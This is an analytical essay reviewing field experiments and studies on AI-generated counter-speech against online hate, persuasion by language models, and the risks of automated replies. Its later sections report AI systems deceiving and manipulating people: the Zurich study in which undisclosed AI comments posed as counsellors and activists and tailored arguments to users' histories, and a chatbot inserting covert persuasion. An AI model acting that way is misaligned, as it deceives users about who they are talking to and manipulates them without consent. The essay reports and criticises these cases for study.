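The test had made the detector look better than it was. The detector had 80% accuracy and perfect precision, so all its errors must have been hateful tweets that it failed to flag. It missed 36% of the hateful tweets, so they must have made up about 56% of the test (0.20 / 0.36). In the field, hateful tweets were a small minority. If 19% of flagged tweets were false alarms, the detector wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless tweets. A detector with that error rate has a 37% chance of making no false alarms on 100 harmless test tweets, so perfect precision in a small test is weak evidence of high precision in the field. The news had also changed. Poland and Ukraine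 were in a dispute over grain, and the detector wrongly flagged many complaints about it as hateful.

The earlier illustration counted a reply to a hateful comment as one unit of good and a false accusation as four units of harm. By that measure, answering all 1,282 tweets would have done 1,044 units of good and 952 of harm, so almost all of the net benefit of answering only the hateful ones would have come from the people who removed the false alarms.

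The other 168 rejected drafts answered hateful tweets. Reviewers rejected 91 for low quality, 43 for being off topic, 16 for false or unverified claims, 15 for citing an article that didn't support the draft, and three for being controversial. One of those three defended Ukrainians as "our workforce". The rate of invented claims was much lower than the 10% that Lisker and colleagues found when models had no sources, although reviewers may have missed some. GPT-4 also sometimes tried to debunk true statements because they were slightly critical of Ukrainians.

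### Fewer likes, more replies

The bot posted 753 replies, and 729 tweets remained in the control group. Podolak and colleagues measured how many likes each hateful tweet gained per view, from shortly after its detection until six days after the last round of replies. They analysed original tweets separately from tweets that were themselves replies, and used two thresholds for the minimum number of new views. They also counted replies, excluding the bot's own. The table gives both measures per 1,000 views.

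| Hateful tweets | Likes without bot | Likes with bot | p | Replies without bot | Replies with bot | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, at least 10 new views | 34.6 | 26.6 | 0.027 | 3.2 | 8.1 | 0.001 |
| Original, at least 100 | 36.5 | 33.7 | 0.279 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 0.123 |
| Reply, at least 10 | 33.1 | 36.2 | 0.775 | 2.8 | 13.4 | < 0.001 |
| Reply, at least 100 | 37.9 | 31.9 | 0.148 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 0.140 |

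The main result is the 23% fall in likes in the first row, which has a p-value of 0.027. It is the only one of the four comparisons of likes with a p-value below 0.05, but the tests seem to be one-sided, checking only for a fall, because a rise of three likes in the third row has a p-value of 0.775. A two-sided test would roughly double the first row's p-value to 0.054. Podolak and colleagues also give a p-value of 0.003 from a resampling method, but this is too small because they resampled only the control tweets and treated the other group's average as exact.

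The average also gives every tweet the same weight, whether it gained 12 views or 240,000. The difference is much smaller in the second row, so most of the fall came from tweets that gained fewer than 100 views. On a tweet that gains 50 views, eight fewer likes per 1,000 views is less than half a like.

The increase in replies is statistically stronger but harder to interpret, because Podolak and colleagues didn't classify the extra replies. These could have come from people supporting the refugees, people agreeing with the tweet's author, or the author arguing with the bot. The researchers suggest that people are more willing to join a discussion once someone else has. If likes and replies both count as engagement, the bot reduced it by about 8% under original tweets with at least 10 new views (from 37.8 to 34.7 per 1,000) and raised it by 38% under tweets that were replies (from 35.9 to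 49.6). If a platform promotes posts that start arguments, the bot could therefore give some of these tweets more reach.

A little over half of the bot's replies contained a link to an article. Under original tweets, the bot's replies with a link drew more replies from other users than those without one, but there was no difference in likes. GPT-4 chose when to include a link, so the tweets in the two groups may have differed in other ways.

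### Whether the groups were comparable

Random assignment makes two groups alike on average, but they stay alike only if the researchers then remove tweets from both by the same rules. Podolak and colleagues removed false alarms from both groups, but they removed tweets with weak draft replies only from the group that got replies, because they had no drafts for the control group.

This could bias the result because the weak drafts weren't spread evenly across tweets. GPT-4 often went off topic when a tweet included a video, picture or link that it couldn't see. If such tweets get more likes per view, removing them from one group lowers that group's average even if the bot has no effect.

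The bias would have to be large to explain the whole fall. Reviewers rejected 168 of 1,044 draft replies to hateful tweets, or 16%. If the bot had no effect and the same share applied to the original tweets in the first row, the tweets whose draft replies were rejected would have to average about 76 likes per 1,000 views, nearly three times the average for the rest. That seems unlikely, but a smaller difference could easily account for part of the fall.

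The groups' audiences also look suspiciously different in size. Among original tweets with at least 10 new views, a quarter of the control tweets gained more than 1,701 views, while a quarter of the tweets with a bot reply gained more than 606. Podolak and colleagues take the lower numbers as a sign that the bot didn't spread the hateful tweets. But a reply from an account with no followers seems unlikely to cut a tweet's audience by almost two thirds, so the groups may well have differed from the start.

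Podolak and colleagues also don't explain two gaps in their counts. Reviewers approved 876 drafts, but the bot posted only 753. The control group ended with 729 tweets, but about 1,040 would have remained if it had started at the same size and lost only its share of false alarms.

The researchers could have avoided the bias from rejected drafts by also drafting replies to the control tweets and reviewing them in the same way, without posting them. Another 1,282 drafts would have cost about $62, at roughly five cents each, though reviewing them would have taken much more time.

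### Tailored replies against fixed ones

Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, compared tailored and fixed replies directly. In June and July 2024 they searched X for slurs and other keywords, read the results to pick out hateful posts, and randomly assigned the users who wrote them to five groups. One group got no reply. The other four got replies that either appealed to empathy or warned of consequences, and were either fixed or written for the specific post by Llama 3, a freely available model with 70 billion parameters.

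Llama 3 was prompted to write replies of two or three short sentences. Empathy replies had to explain why the post was harmful and consider how the people it attacked would feel. Warning replies had to mention possible damage to the personal and professional life of the post's author. The model had no articles to draw on, so the replies were tailored but not especially informed.

The researchers posted the replies from accounts made to look like ordinary people's, with unisex English names and posts about things like sunsets. They replied to each user once. The analysis covered 2,664 users over two weeks, with up to 100 posts from each. Toxicity in the table is the change in the average Perspective score of a user's posts.

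| Reply | Authors who deleted the post | Hateful posts in two weeks | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Fixed, empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Tailored, empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Fixed, warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| Tailored, warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

Only fixed warnings had a significant benefit. After adjustment for users' earlier behaviour, they reduced the average number of hateful posts by 1.03 (p = 0.022), or about 11% of the control group's average. Tailored empathy made users less likely to delete their post, lowering the deletion rate by 2.89 percentage points (p = 0.035). If the groups were about equal in size, roughly 20 people deleted their post after tailored empathy, compared with 38 in the control group.

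It's doubtful that the language model caused this drop in deletion. Fixed empathy messages lowered deletion by almost as much, 2.62 points (p = 0.055), so the appeal to empathy is at least as likely a cause as the use of a language model. Users who got tailored empathy messages also wrote fewer hateful posts than the control group, but that difference wasn't significant.

The evidence against using the model comes mainly from two direct comparisons. Users who got tailored warnings posted 0.84 more hateful posts than those who got fixed warnings (p = 0.032). Tailored empathetic messages raised toxicity by 2.80 points more than fixed ones did (p = 0.048). The first result was no longer significant (p = 0.107) when Bär and colleagues allowed the effect to differ for users who pay for X Premium. Compared with no reply, none of the four messages had a significant effect on toxicity.

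Four kinds of reply and three outcomes make 12 comparisons with the control group, and comparing tailored with fixed replies adds six. About one of these 18 tests should have a p-value below 0.05 by chance, and four did. None would pass a Bonferroni correction, a strict method that divides 0.05 by the number of tests and here requires a p-value below 0.0028. The results therefore justify the phrase "may backfire" but not the stronger claim that the replies do backfire.

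Bär and colleagues doubt that they missed small benefits, because they studied more people than earlier experiments did. But they divided those people among five groups of about 533 each. By the formula given earlier, a comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.17 standard deviations. The effects Hangartner and colleagues found on later tweets were smaller than that.

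The tailored messages also differed from the fixed ones in ways other than relevance to the post. A model wrote them, and they were probably longer, since they had 30 to 40 words and the example Bär and colleagues give of a generic message has ten. A group that got tailored replies written by people would have helped to separate the effect of tailoring from that of the model's style.

### Why the two experiments differ

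The two results are compatible because they concern different people. Podolak and colleagues measured how readers responded to a hateful tweet, but not what its author did next. Bär and colleagues studied authors' later behavior and did not measure likes, which they call a secondary outcome, along with views. A public correction could discourage readers from liking a post while making its author less willing to back down. For someone who replies mainly to influence bystanders, likes are more relevant than the author's later posts.

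The experiments also differed in whether the bot disclosed that it was a bot, and the disclosed bot had the better result, although Rogers, in *Automatically Generating Counter-Speech*, cites a finding that disclosure significantly reduces people's trust in counter-speech. Bär and colleagues suggest that their recipients recognised the tailored messages as machine-written and felt deceived. That is possible, but they didn't ask the recipients, and it wouldn't explain why fixed empathy messages did badly too. Testing the effect of disclosure would require disclosing the bot to some authors, chosen at random, and not to others.

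The platform may also have changed. Hangartner and colleagues found that a similar kind of empathy message raised deletion by 8.4 points in the winter of 2020–21. Bär and colleagues think that X had become more hostile by 2024, so authors had less to fear from disapproval. This would also explain why the fixed empathy messages no longer worked, though chance could explain part of the reversal. Greater hostility would not explain as well why Podolak and colleagues got a better result, since they ran their experiment only ten months earlier, in Polish and on a single topic.

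The choice of model probably mattered less than the articles. Bär and colleagues also tried GPT-4 and found no difference in quality between its replies and Llama 3's. But Podolak's GPT-4 could use the articles to cite how much tax Ukrainians pay in Poland, while Llama 3 could only explain why a post was hurtful. This makes the Polish experiment the closest to a field test of counter-narratives, as opposed to counter-speech in general. No group received replies written without the articles, so the experiment can't show whether the facts helped.

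Later research hasn't settled these questions. *Beyond automation* (Cosola, Paciello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of counter-speech written by AI with some human involvement, and found that only a few tested it in real settings or measured long-term effects. Cima and colleagues call Bär's experiment the closest work to their own, but Cima's study was a survey and used an older model. Rogers calls the evidence on effectiveness mixed, but two of the three studies she discusses, on the CONAN suggestion tool and the Reddit bot, didn't use a language model to write replies.

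There seems to be no published field experiment on hate speech that used a language model released in 2025 or 2026. Newer models are better at persuasion in other settings. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven of them on 19,145 people and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. The experiments with GPT-4 and Llama 3 therefore don't show that today's models can't write an effective reply, though success with survey participants may not carry over to people who have just posted abuse.

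### An uninvited reply and a willing conversation

AI has changed minds most in experiments where people agreed to talk to it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that people became less convinced of a conspiracy theory after discussing it with a chatbot, and that the effect lasted. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an average reduction in conspiracy beliefs of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of such dialogues. That is several times the effect of the empathy message on later xenophobic tweets in the experiment by Hangartner and colleagues, but a belief reported in a survey is much easier to change than a habit of posting.

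Part of the difference comes from the conversation itself. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Some participants read a 200-word message instead. On a scale of 0 to 100, a conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions by 2.9 points more than its message did, or 41% more, which implies that the message alone changed them by about seven points. For GPT-4.5, the conversation was 52% more persuasive than the message.

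A single message can therefore have about two thirds of the immediate effect of a conversation, at least when someone is paid to read it and nobody else is watching. Someone who writes a hateful post may not finish reading a reply, and may care more about how their followers see the exchange than about whether the reply is right.

The 2025 experiments also suggest that knowing about the person adds little. Giving the models information about participants' views and backgrounds raised the effect by only 0.43 points on average. Cima and colleagues similarly got only small gains from using commenters' past posts. Every model in the 2025 conversations was still responding to what the participant had just written, so the result doesn't show that a reply can be written without considering the comment.

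Length seems to matter much more. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. It still led by 4.1 points after the debaters had trained with it. The lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages. Under these limits, its messages averaged 55 words instead of 294, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37.

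Counter-speech bots have less room to write than the restricted AI, which wrote about 350 words over about six turns. In the field experiments, Llama 3 had a limit of 30 to 40 words and GPT-4 had a limit of 200 characters. Replies to tweets are too short for a language model to use the advantage that seems to make it more persuasive than people. It can still write far more replies than people can, but each one may be no more convincing than a competent person's.

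The effects of conversations also fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When the 2026 team contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Since 14-minute conversations had so little lasting effect, a single uninvited sentence may have no measurable lasting effect.

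Velez and colleagues compared invited and uninvited persuasion in the same sample. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 Americans use it for everyday tasks. For one group, the chatbot inserted arguments against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an ordinary version and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

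Eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a specific payment, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert effect was smaller partly because 40% of the people in that group never came across the subject. Adjusting for who received the arguments raised the estimate to only 0.068 (about 0.034 divided by 0.51, the increase in the share of people reached). The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

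A reply to a hateful post is short and uninvited, like the covert arguments, but its purpose is obvious, as in the open conversation. Velez and colleagues didn't test that combination. Users found even their restrained chatbot slightly more biased than the ordinary version and were less willing to keep using it, so people can resent uninvited persuasion even when it is mild.

A bot could try to turn the first kind of exchange into the second by asking a question and then answering whatever the author writes back. Song and colleagues found that many authors on Reddit come back after a reply. Neither field experiment tested a longer exchange, which might hold the author's attention long enough to matter or might just extend a quarrel that other people have to read.

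### Persuasion and accuracy

A counter-narrative is supposed to be informed, and the methods that make AI more persuasive can make it less accurate. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that, of eight strategies, telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, making it 27% more persuasive than a basic prompt did. But under that instruction the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for the newer of two versions of GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one experiment. With the combination of model, prompt and training they estimated to be most persuasive, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

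The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. This suggests that people who write counter-narratives can insist on accuracy without losing much persuasiveness. Giving the model verified articles, as in Poland, should help keep replies accurate, though the model can still misuse them.

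The danger is greater for a developer who trains a model on results. Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to pick, from at least 12 possible answers, the one it predicted would most change a participant's mind. This method, much like the best-of-ten selection that Hong and colleagues tried for civility, made freely available models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The loss is small, but the method does not correct it, because a false claim that persuades scores as well as a true one.

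Readers can't be relied on to notice false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much participants felt their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also as closely linked as true ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. Someone other than the reader therefore has to check the facts. A reviewer can do this for a single reply by holding it back for 45 minutes, but checking isn't feasible in a live conversation with 37 checkable claims in about 14 minutes, given that the experts who worked with Martone and colleagues needed eight minutes for two sentences.

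## Effects on bystanders, targets and communities

Most of the field experiments measured what authors did after a reply. But a hateful comment may have thousands of other readers, some of whom belong to the group it attacks. A reply that has no effect on the author may still be worth sending if it shows readers that other people object, supports the targets, or makes someone less likely to stay in a hateful forum. These effects all belong in b, the benefit of a reply, but they are harder to measure than an author's later posts because most people who read a thread write nothing.

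### How a reply signals a norm

People who read a thread can't see what its silent readers think, so they guess from the comments. If a comment like "People from Northland only move here to live off our taxes" has stood for a day without an objection, a reader may conclude that most people on the site agree or don't mind. Someone who disagrees may then keep quiet for fear of being alone, which strengthens the impression for the next reader. A visible objection can break this cycle.

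*Echoes of Norms* distinguishes descriptive norms (what people commonly do) from injunctive norms (what people consider appropriate). "Plenty of us here get on fine with Northlanders" is evidence of a descriptive norm, while "We don't talk about people that way here" states an injunctive one. A bot that a platform labels as its own can state the platform's rules, but its replies are not evidence of how many people agree with those rules.

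Garland, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Impact and Dynamics of Hate and Counter Speech Online*, support the argument with research on bullying. Bullies look for an approving crowd, and witnesses are more likely to step in when they expect their peers to back them. Garland and colleagues also note that visible opposition can have the opposite effect and may prompt people who share the hateful view to post more.

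### Whether bystanders join in

Jia and Schumann (2025), in *Tackling hate speech online*, ran a randomised experiment on whether a reply to hate speech encourages other people to act. In July 2022 they showed 250 adults in Britain a Twitter thread in which someone answered a post with racist abuse of Chinese people. One group saw no reply to the abuse. The other four groups each saw a different kind of reply, which tried to educate the abuser, called on others to intervene, changed the subject, or returned the abuse. Participants then rated how likely they were to do eight things, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings for four of these, from the 246 people who passed an attention check.

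| Reply shown | Report the racist tweet | Try to educate its author | Comfort the target | Ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.70 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 3.62 |
| Educating the author | 3.22 | 2.14 | 2.76 | 4.10 |
| Calling on others | 3.71 | 2.10 | 2.76 | 3.45 |
| Changing the subject | 3.60 | 1.84 | 2.76 | 4.16 |
| Abusing the author | 3.30 | 1.75 | 2.34 | 3.94 |

People who saw someone change the subject were more inclined to ignore the racist tweet (p = 0.007). None of the other predictions held up. When the researchers compared all five groups on each of the eight intentions, they found no significant differences after adjusting for multiple tests.

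The educating reply, the closest of the four to a counter-narrative, may also have made people more inclined to ignore the tweet. It raised the average intention to ignore it by 0.48 points, compared with 0.54 for changing the subject. Jia and Schumann hadn't predicted this and didn't test it separately, but their averages and standard deviations imply a p-value of about 0.02 before any adjustment. Perhaps people feel that a sensible reply has dealt with the matter. If so, one reply won't set off the further objections that supporters of counter-speech hope for.

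With about 50 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.57 standard deviations or more. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would take nearly 400 people per group, by the formula given earlier. About half of the participants were of Chinese descent, so the averages mix the reactions of bystanders and targets.

Stated intentions are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. Jia and Schumann asked for every rating twice, the second time after reminding participants that their answers were confidential, which they hoped would encourage candour. Instead, participants became more willing to say they would educate the author and less willing to say they would agree with him, which suggests that some were still giving the answers they thought they should give.

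The Civilbot study, *Echoes of Norms*, used interviews as well as ratings. Its 52 Chinese participants, whose average age was 20, were active online and didn't endorse hate, but rarely spoke up against it. Each participant read eight hateful posts, all followed by a reply from Civilbot, on an imitation of the question-and-answer site Zhihu. GPT-5 wrote the replies, and the researchers checked that each one followed its assigned strategy.

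Participants rated the replies an average of 3.33 out of 5 for credibility but only 2.84 for the strength of their reasons. Participants' confidence in answering hate and their willingness to take part rose only slightly after they read a reply. Everyone saw replies to all eight posts, so the study can't separate the effect of reading a reply from the effect of answering the same questions twice.

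The researchers varied whether a reply appealed to reason or emotion, whether its tone was positive or negative, and whether it was a question. Participants thought better of replies that appealed to reason, but none of the three features significantly affected confidence or willingness to respond. The paper's claim that tone influences behaviour rests on the interviews, since the statistical test gave a p-value of 0.198.

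The interviews suggest why the average changed so little. A good reply encouraged some participants to join in but made others feel they didn't need to. A poor reply discouraged some, who reasoned that if an AI couldn't answer the post, they couldn't either, but it provoked others into correcting it. An average near zero, in this study or in Jia and Schumann's, could therefore hide effects in both directions.

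Many participants said they would rather "like" a reply than write one. Likes may be a better measure of bystanders' reactions than new comments, since they take almost no effort and show other readers how much support each side has. The Polish field experiment counted likes on the hateful tweets, but its evidence that replies reduced those likes was uncertain.

### Whether targets feel supported

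Obermaier and colleagues list several harms that hate speech can do to the people who see it, including lower wellbeing, less trust in others and withdrawal from debate. They say supportive messages can reduce the harm to targets. Their evidence includes a 2023 study by Obermaier, Schmuck and Saleem on Muslims who read Islamophobic comments and replies to those comments. They also cite a 2024 study by Van Houtven and colleagues for the claim that counter-speech reduces negative effects on targets. They give no effect sizes when citing these studies.

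The report quotes one reply from the 2023 study: "These are just insinuations against Muslims that are totally inappropriate and wrong." The reply contains no facts and would be unlikely to persuade the person it answers. If such a reply helps, it is probably because readers see that someone objected, and a careful argument may add little.

The 2023 study also looked at whether Muslims intended to respond themselves, and Jia and Schumann cite it as evidence that counter-speech encourages more counter-speech. Intending to respond is a different outcome from feeling supported, because someone who feels supported may find the courage to reply or may be relieved that they don't have to.

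Targets probably care more than anyone else about who sends the reply. Several Civilbot participants found "I stand with" statements from a bot hollow or absurd. One said, "If a real person says it, I believe they mean it." Most of these participants were bystanders guessing how support would come across. But Obermaier and colleagues also warn that AI-written replies may not seem empathetic or authentic. This fits the earlier point that an assurance of equal standing means little if no fellow citizen wrote it.

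None of the field experiments described earlier included a survey of how targets felt. A fairly simple experiment could fill some of this gap. Researchers could randomly assign members of an attacked group to see a hateful comment with no reply, with a reply from a named person, or with the same reply from a labelled bot, then ask how welcome they would feel on the site. Using the same words in both replies would separate the effect of the text from the effect of knowing who sent it.

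### Organised and lone counter-speakers

*Combatting online hate* (2024) describes replying to hate as a collective action problem, in which everyone benefits if someone acts but no individual has much reason to. If a reply is worth a penny to each of 1,000 readers and costs its writer a pound's worth of time and worry, it produces ten pounds of benefit, but the writer's own share is a penny.

Organising can make objecting less risky, because members can defend one another when the person they criticise retaliates. Chung and colleagues cite interviews in which members of a counter-speech campaign said that speaking publicly had made them feel more courageous. Organising also shows readers several objections at once, and a few extra objections may draw in many more people. For example, ten readers might all disapprove of a comment, but the boldest will object only after seeing three objections,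 the next only after seeing four, and so on. Three initial objections would then lead all ten to object, while one would lead none of them to.

Schieb and Preuss (2016) used a simulation to study how the number of counter-speakers affects a discussion. Chung and colleagues cite their work as finding that a small group of counter-speakers can shape a discussion when its audience holds moderate views. This makes sense, since people without firm opinions are the easiest to sway. But a simulation only computes what would happen if people followed the rules its designers chose. It can help researchers choose which proportions to test, but it can't show that real readers follow those rules.

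The largest body of real evidence comes from Germany. Reconquista Germanica, a far-right group, formed before the 2017 election to help the party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD). Its leaders issued daily orders about whom to attack online. In late April 2018, shortly after journalists exposed the group, a television satirist encouraged people to form Reconquista Internet. Members of the new group responded to calls for help from people under attack. It had 62,000 registered users at its peak, and 4,000 to 5,000 active members within a few months.

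Garland and colleagues collected 181,370 Twitter conversations from 2015 to 2018 that began with tweets from 23 accounts belonging to German news organisations, journalists and public figures. They trained a classifier on tweets by members of a hate group and a counter-speech group, and it labelled other tweets as hate or counter-speech if they closely resembled one group's tweets. Until May 2018, about 30% of tweets were hate and 13% were counter-speech. By the autumn, hate had fallen to around 25% and counter-speech had risen to 21% or 22%.

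Part of this fall occurs because added counter-speech increases the total number of tweets. If 30 of 100 tweets are hate and 13 are counter-speech, adding 11 counter-speech tweets raises the share of counter-speech to about 22% and lowers the share of hate to 27%, although nobody has posted any less hate. The growth of counter-speech could account for about three of the five percentage points by itself. Readers would still see a different balance, because counter-speech rose from 30% to about 46% of the tweets that took a side.

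The labels are also broader than the definitions used in this field. A 30% share of hate is about a hundred times the average base rate that Tonneau and colleagues found in their 2026 study of Twitter. Some of the difference arises because the sample consisted of accounts that Reconquista Germanica often targeted, but the classifier also counted tweets as hate because they sounded like that group. Typical counter-speech included tweets calling AfD voters Nazis, which few NGOs would accept as counter-narratives.

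Garland and colleagues then tested whether the share of each kind of tweet on one day predicted the shares on later days. The results differed between periods.

| Period | Organised groups | After more counter-speech | After more hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2016 | Neither | Less hate | More hate, less counter-speech |
| January 2017 to April 2018 | Reconquista Germanica | More hate, less counter-speech | More hate |
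| May to December 2018 | Both | Less hate, more counter-speech | No significant change |

Counter-speech by people acting alone was followed by less hate when those posting hate were also acting alone, but by more hate once they had organised. This fits the idea that visible support emboldens people on either side.

Garland and colleagues make no causal claim, because other events could have affected the outcome. Germany had large far-right rallies and counter-protests in 2018, and the journalists' exposure of Reconquista Germanica may have weakened it before its opponents acted. During a backlash that lasted several months after Reconquista Internet's early success, conversations tended to become more hateful after almost any kind of tweet.

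### Which kinds of reply precede less hate

*Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (Jana Lasser and colleagues, final version 2025) compares different kinds of tweets in German conversations from the same four years. Garland co-wrote it, so it is not an independent check on the earlier study.

Lasser and colleagues looked at the next tweet by the person who received a reply, the rest of the conversation, and the discussion on later days. Plain opinions without insults were linked to less hate in all three. Sarcasm was reliably linked to less hate only over the rest of a conversation, and in some conversations hate rose briefly first.

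People who received a constructive comment tended to answer with a more toxic tweet, though not reliably a more hateful one. Toxicity was lower on the following days, but speech became more extreme, meaning more like that of one of the two organised groups. The constructive category combined facts and honest questions with warnings and criticism of people's wording, so these results don't isolate the effect of counter-narratives. Appeals to empathy were too rare to analyse.

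Tweets that mentioned the writer's own group or another group usually preceded more hate, even when the writer described the groups as equals. This is consistent with Lepoutre's concern that answering a slander draws more attention to the group's standing. It is a problem for counter-narrative writers, who can't easily give employment figures for people from Northland without mentioning them. Angry tweets also tended to precede more hate. More surprisingly, so did enthusiastic and proud ones in the long run, perhaps because people used them to rally their own side.

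The classifiers labelled every tweet in these conversations, including those that did not respond to hate. The advantage of plain opinions may therefore reflect ordinary conversation more than counter-speech. Calm discussions may also attract calm replies.

### Newcomers to hateful forums

Replying to newcomers in a hateful forum might discourage some of them from staying. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, studied people whose first comment in one of 104 hateful Reddit forums contained hate speech. The researchers formed 16,513 sets of three newcomers, matched on 13 characteristics, including what the comment said, how busy the thread was and how active the person had been on Reddit. In each set, one newcomer got no reply, one got counter-speech and one got some other reply.

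Hickey and colleagues measured whether a newcomer later posted in a different thread in the same forum. They didn't count further comments in the original thread, because an argument can keep someone posting there while putting them off the forum as a whole.

Newcomers were 2.0 percentage points less likely to continue if they received counter-speech (p = 0.001) and 3.1 points more likely to continue if they received a hateful reply. They were also more likely to continue if their comments had more upvotes. All three results are consistent with people staying where they feel welcome.

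If the effect is causal, it takes about 50 replies to make one newcomer leave. That is more than the 12 to 28 messages needed for each extra deletion in the Twitter experiments, but one early departure may prevent many posts. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because the language model that identified counter-speech was right about 81% of the time, and mislabelled replies would probably dilute the result.

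However, matching can't remove unrecorded differences. For example, someone who visits a forum only to provoke people might attract more objections and would have left anyway. Hickey and colleagues also can't tell whether newcomers who stopped posting changed their minds, kept reading or moved their hate to another site.

The counter-speech in these forums was often hostile. Its average toxicity score was 88% higher than that of replies that were neither hateful nor counter-speech. The scores barely changed when the researchers removed quotations and replaced common slurs with neutral words, so quoted slurs don't explain the difference. When they left out the most toxic counter-speech, the remaining replies still had an effect of 2.0 points. For toxic counter-speech alone, the estimate was a 12.7-point increase in the chance of continuing, but it was too uncertain to rule out no effect (p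 = 0.13).

More toxic replies were more likely to get toxic answers. Insulting newcomers was therefore not measurably more effective at getting them to leave, and it prolonged the quarrel for everyone else reading the thread.

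## Risks of automated replies

The measured benefits of replies are small or uncertain, so even a little harm from a bot can outweigh them. Some of that harm comes from ordinary mistakes, which multiply as the bot sends more replies. Other problems are specific to automation. Readers may not know whether a person wrote the reply, one operator can fill a whole thread, and a fault can reach thousands of people before anyone notices it.

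### Harm to commenters and targets

A bot that mistakes a harmless comment for hate speech publicly accuses an innocent person. Without its human reviewers, the Polish bot described earlier would have replied to 238 harmless tweets in under four weeks.

People have more protection when a platform deletes their post by mistake than when a bot wrongly accuses them of hate speech. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, a platform must give its reasons for removing or demoting a post, and most platforms must also offer an appeal. An automated reply doesn't restrict the post, so these rights probably don't apply. The bot's operator can delete the reply and apologise, but many readers will have seen only the accusation. A private message would spare the commenter public embarrassment, but bystanders and the targets of hate speech wouldn't see anyone object. Obermaier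 and colleagues also warn that repeated mistakes could gradually lead people to see counter-speech in general as unfair.

Retaliation is harder to measure. Many of the answers Gennaro and colleagues got were hostile, but nobody recorded whether the posters also retaliated against the people they had first insulted. When a bot sends the reply, the target may be the only person they can retaliate against. Generative AI also makes retaliation easier, and Obermaier and colleagues mention personalised memes, deepfakes and rapid floods of comments.

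Targets can partly protect themselves with tools such as Instagram's Hidden Words, which filters abusive comments, and Block Party, which alerts people close to a user who is under attack. But a filter hides abuse only from the person using it, and the harassment may move to a site where they have no filter. A bot that answers strangers within minutes can't ask the target before replying, as an organisation that knows them could, but its operator can at least stop it from tagging them.

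A reply can also spread the comment it answers, and the Polish bot may have spread some tweets by drawing more replies to them. A platform could prevent some of this by ignoring bot replies when it ranks posts, but it would still count people's replies in any argument the bot started. Outside groups that run bots can't change how the platform ranks posts.

### Hidden accounts and consent

In the best-known case of undisclosed AI replies, which did not involve hate speech, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. According to BGR, the AI posed as trauma counsellors and political activists, among others, and tailored its arguments to users' Reddit histories. The forum's moderators told members about the comments in late April 2025.

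In a draft paper, the researchers estimated that the AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones, Live Science reported. They measured this by the awards that users give to comments that change their minds. The researchers decided not to publish, so the estimate never went through peer review. People who ask for counterarguments are also probably easier to persuade than people who have just posted abuse. More importantly for automated replies, the researchers wrote that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments, so an operator can't count on readers to spot a bot.

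The moderators complained to the university and said people didn't come to the forum "to discuss their views with AI or to be experimented upon". Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", according to 404 Media. Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study but had given the principal investigator a warning. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules. They said the subject was important enough to justify breaking them, in a defence quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*.

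The experiments by Bilewicz, Bär and their colleagues also used accounts that passed for ordinary people's. Researchers can argue that telling people about an experiment would change how they behave, but that argument doesn't apply to a charity or platform that only wants to answer hate.

Nobody needs permission to answer a public comment, and few people who post abuse would give it. But the forum's members hadn't agreed to receive replies from a bot that posed as a person with relevant experience and analyzed their old posts to find out what would persuade them. A counter-speech bot can avoid both practices. Tailoring replies to a commenter's history added little in the studies described earlier, so its operator would lose little by leaving it out.

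### Suspicion and flooding

Once people know that hidden bots exist, they may suspect that human counter-speakers are bots too. Obermaier and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wischnewski and colleagues, in which people who knew Twitter well were more likely to think an account was a bot if they disagreed with it. Counter-speakers always disagree with the person they answer, so that person can easily dismiss them as bots. Labelling bots only partly solves this, because readers who know that some bots are unlabelled may still doubt a person without a label.

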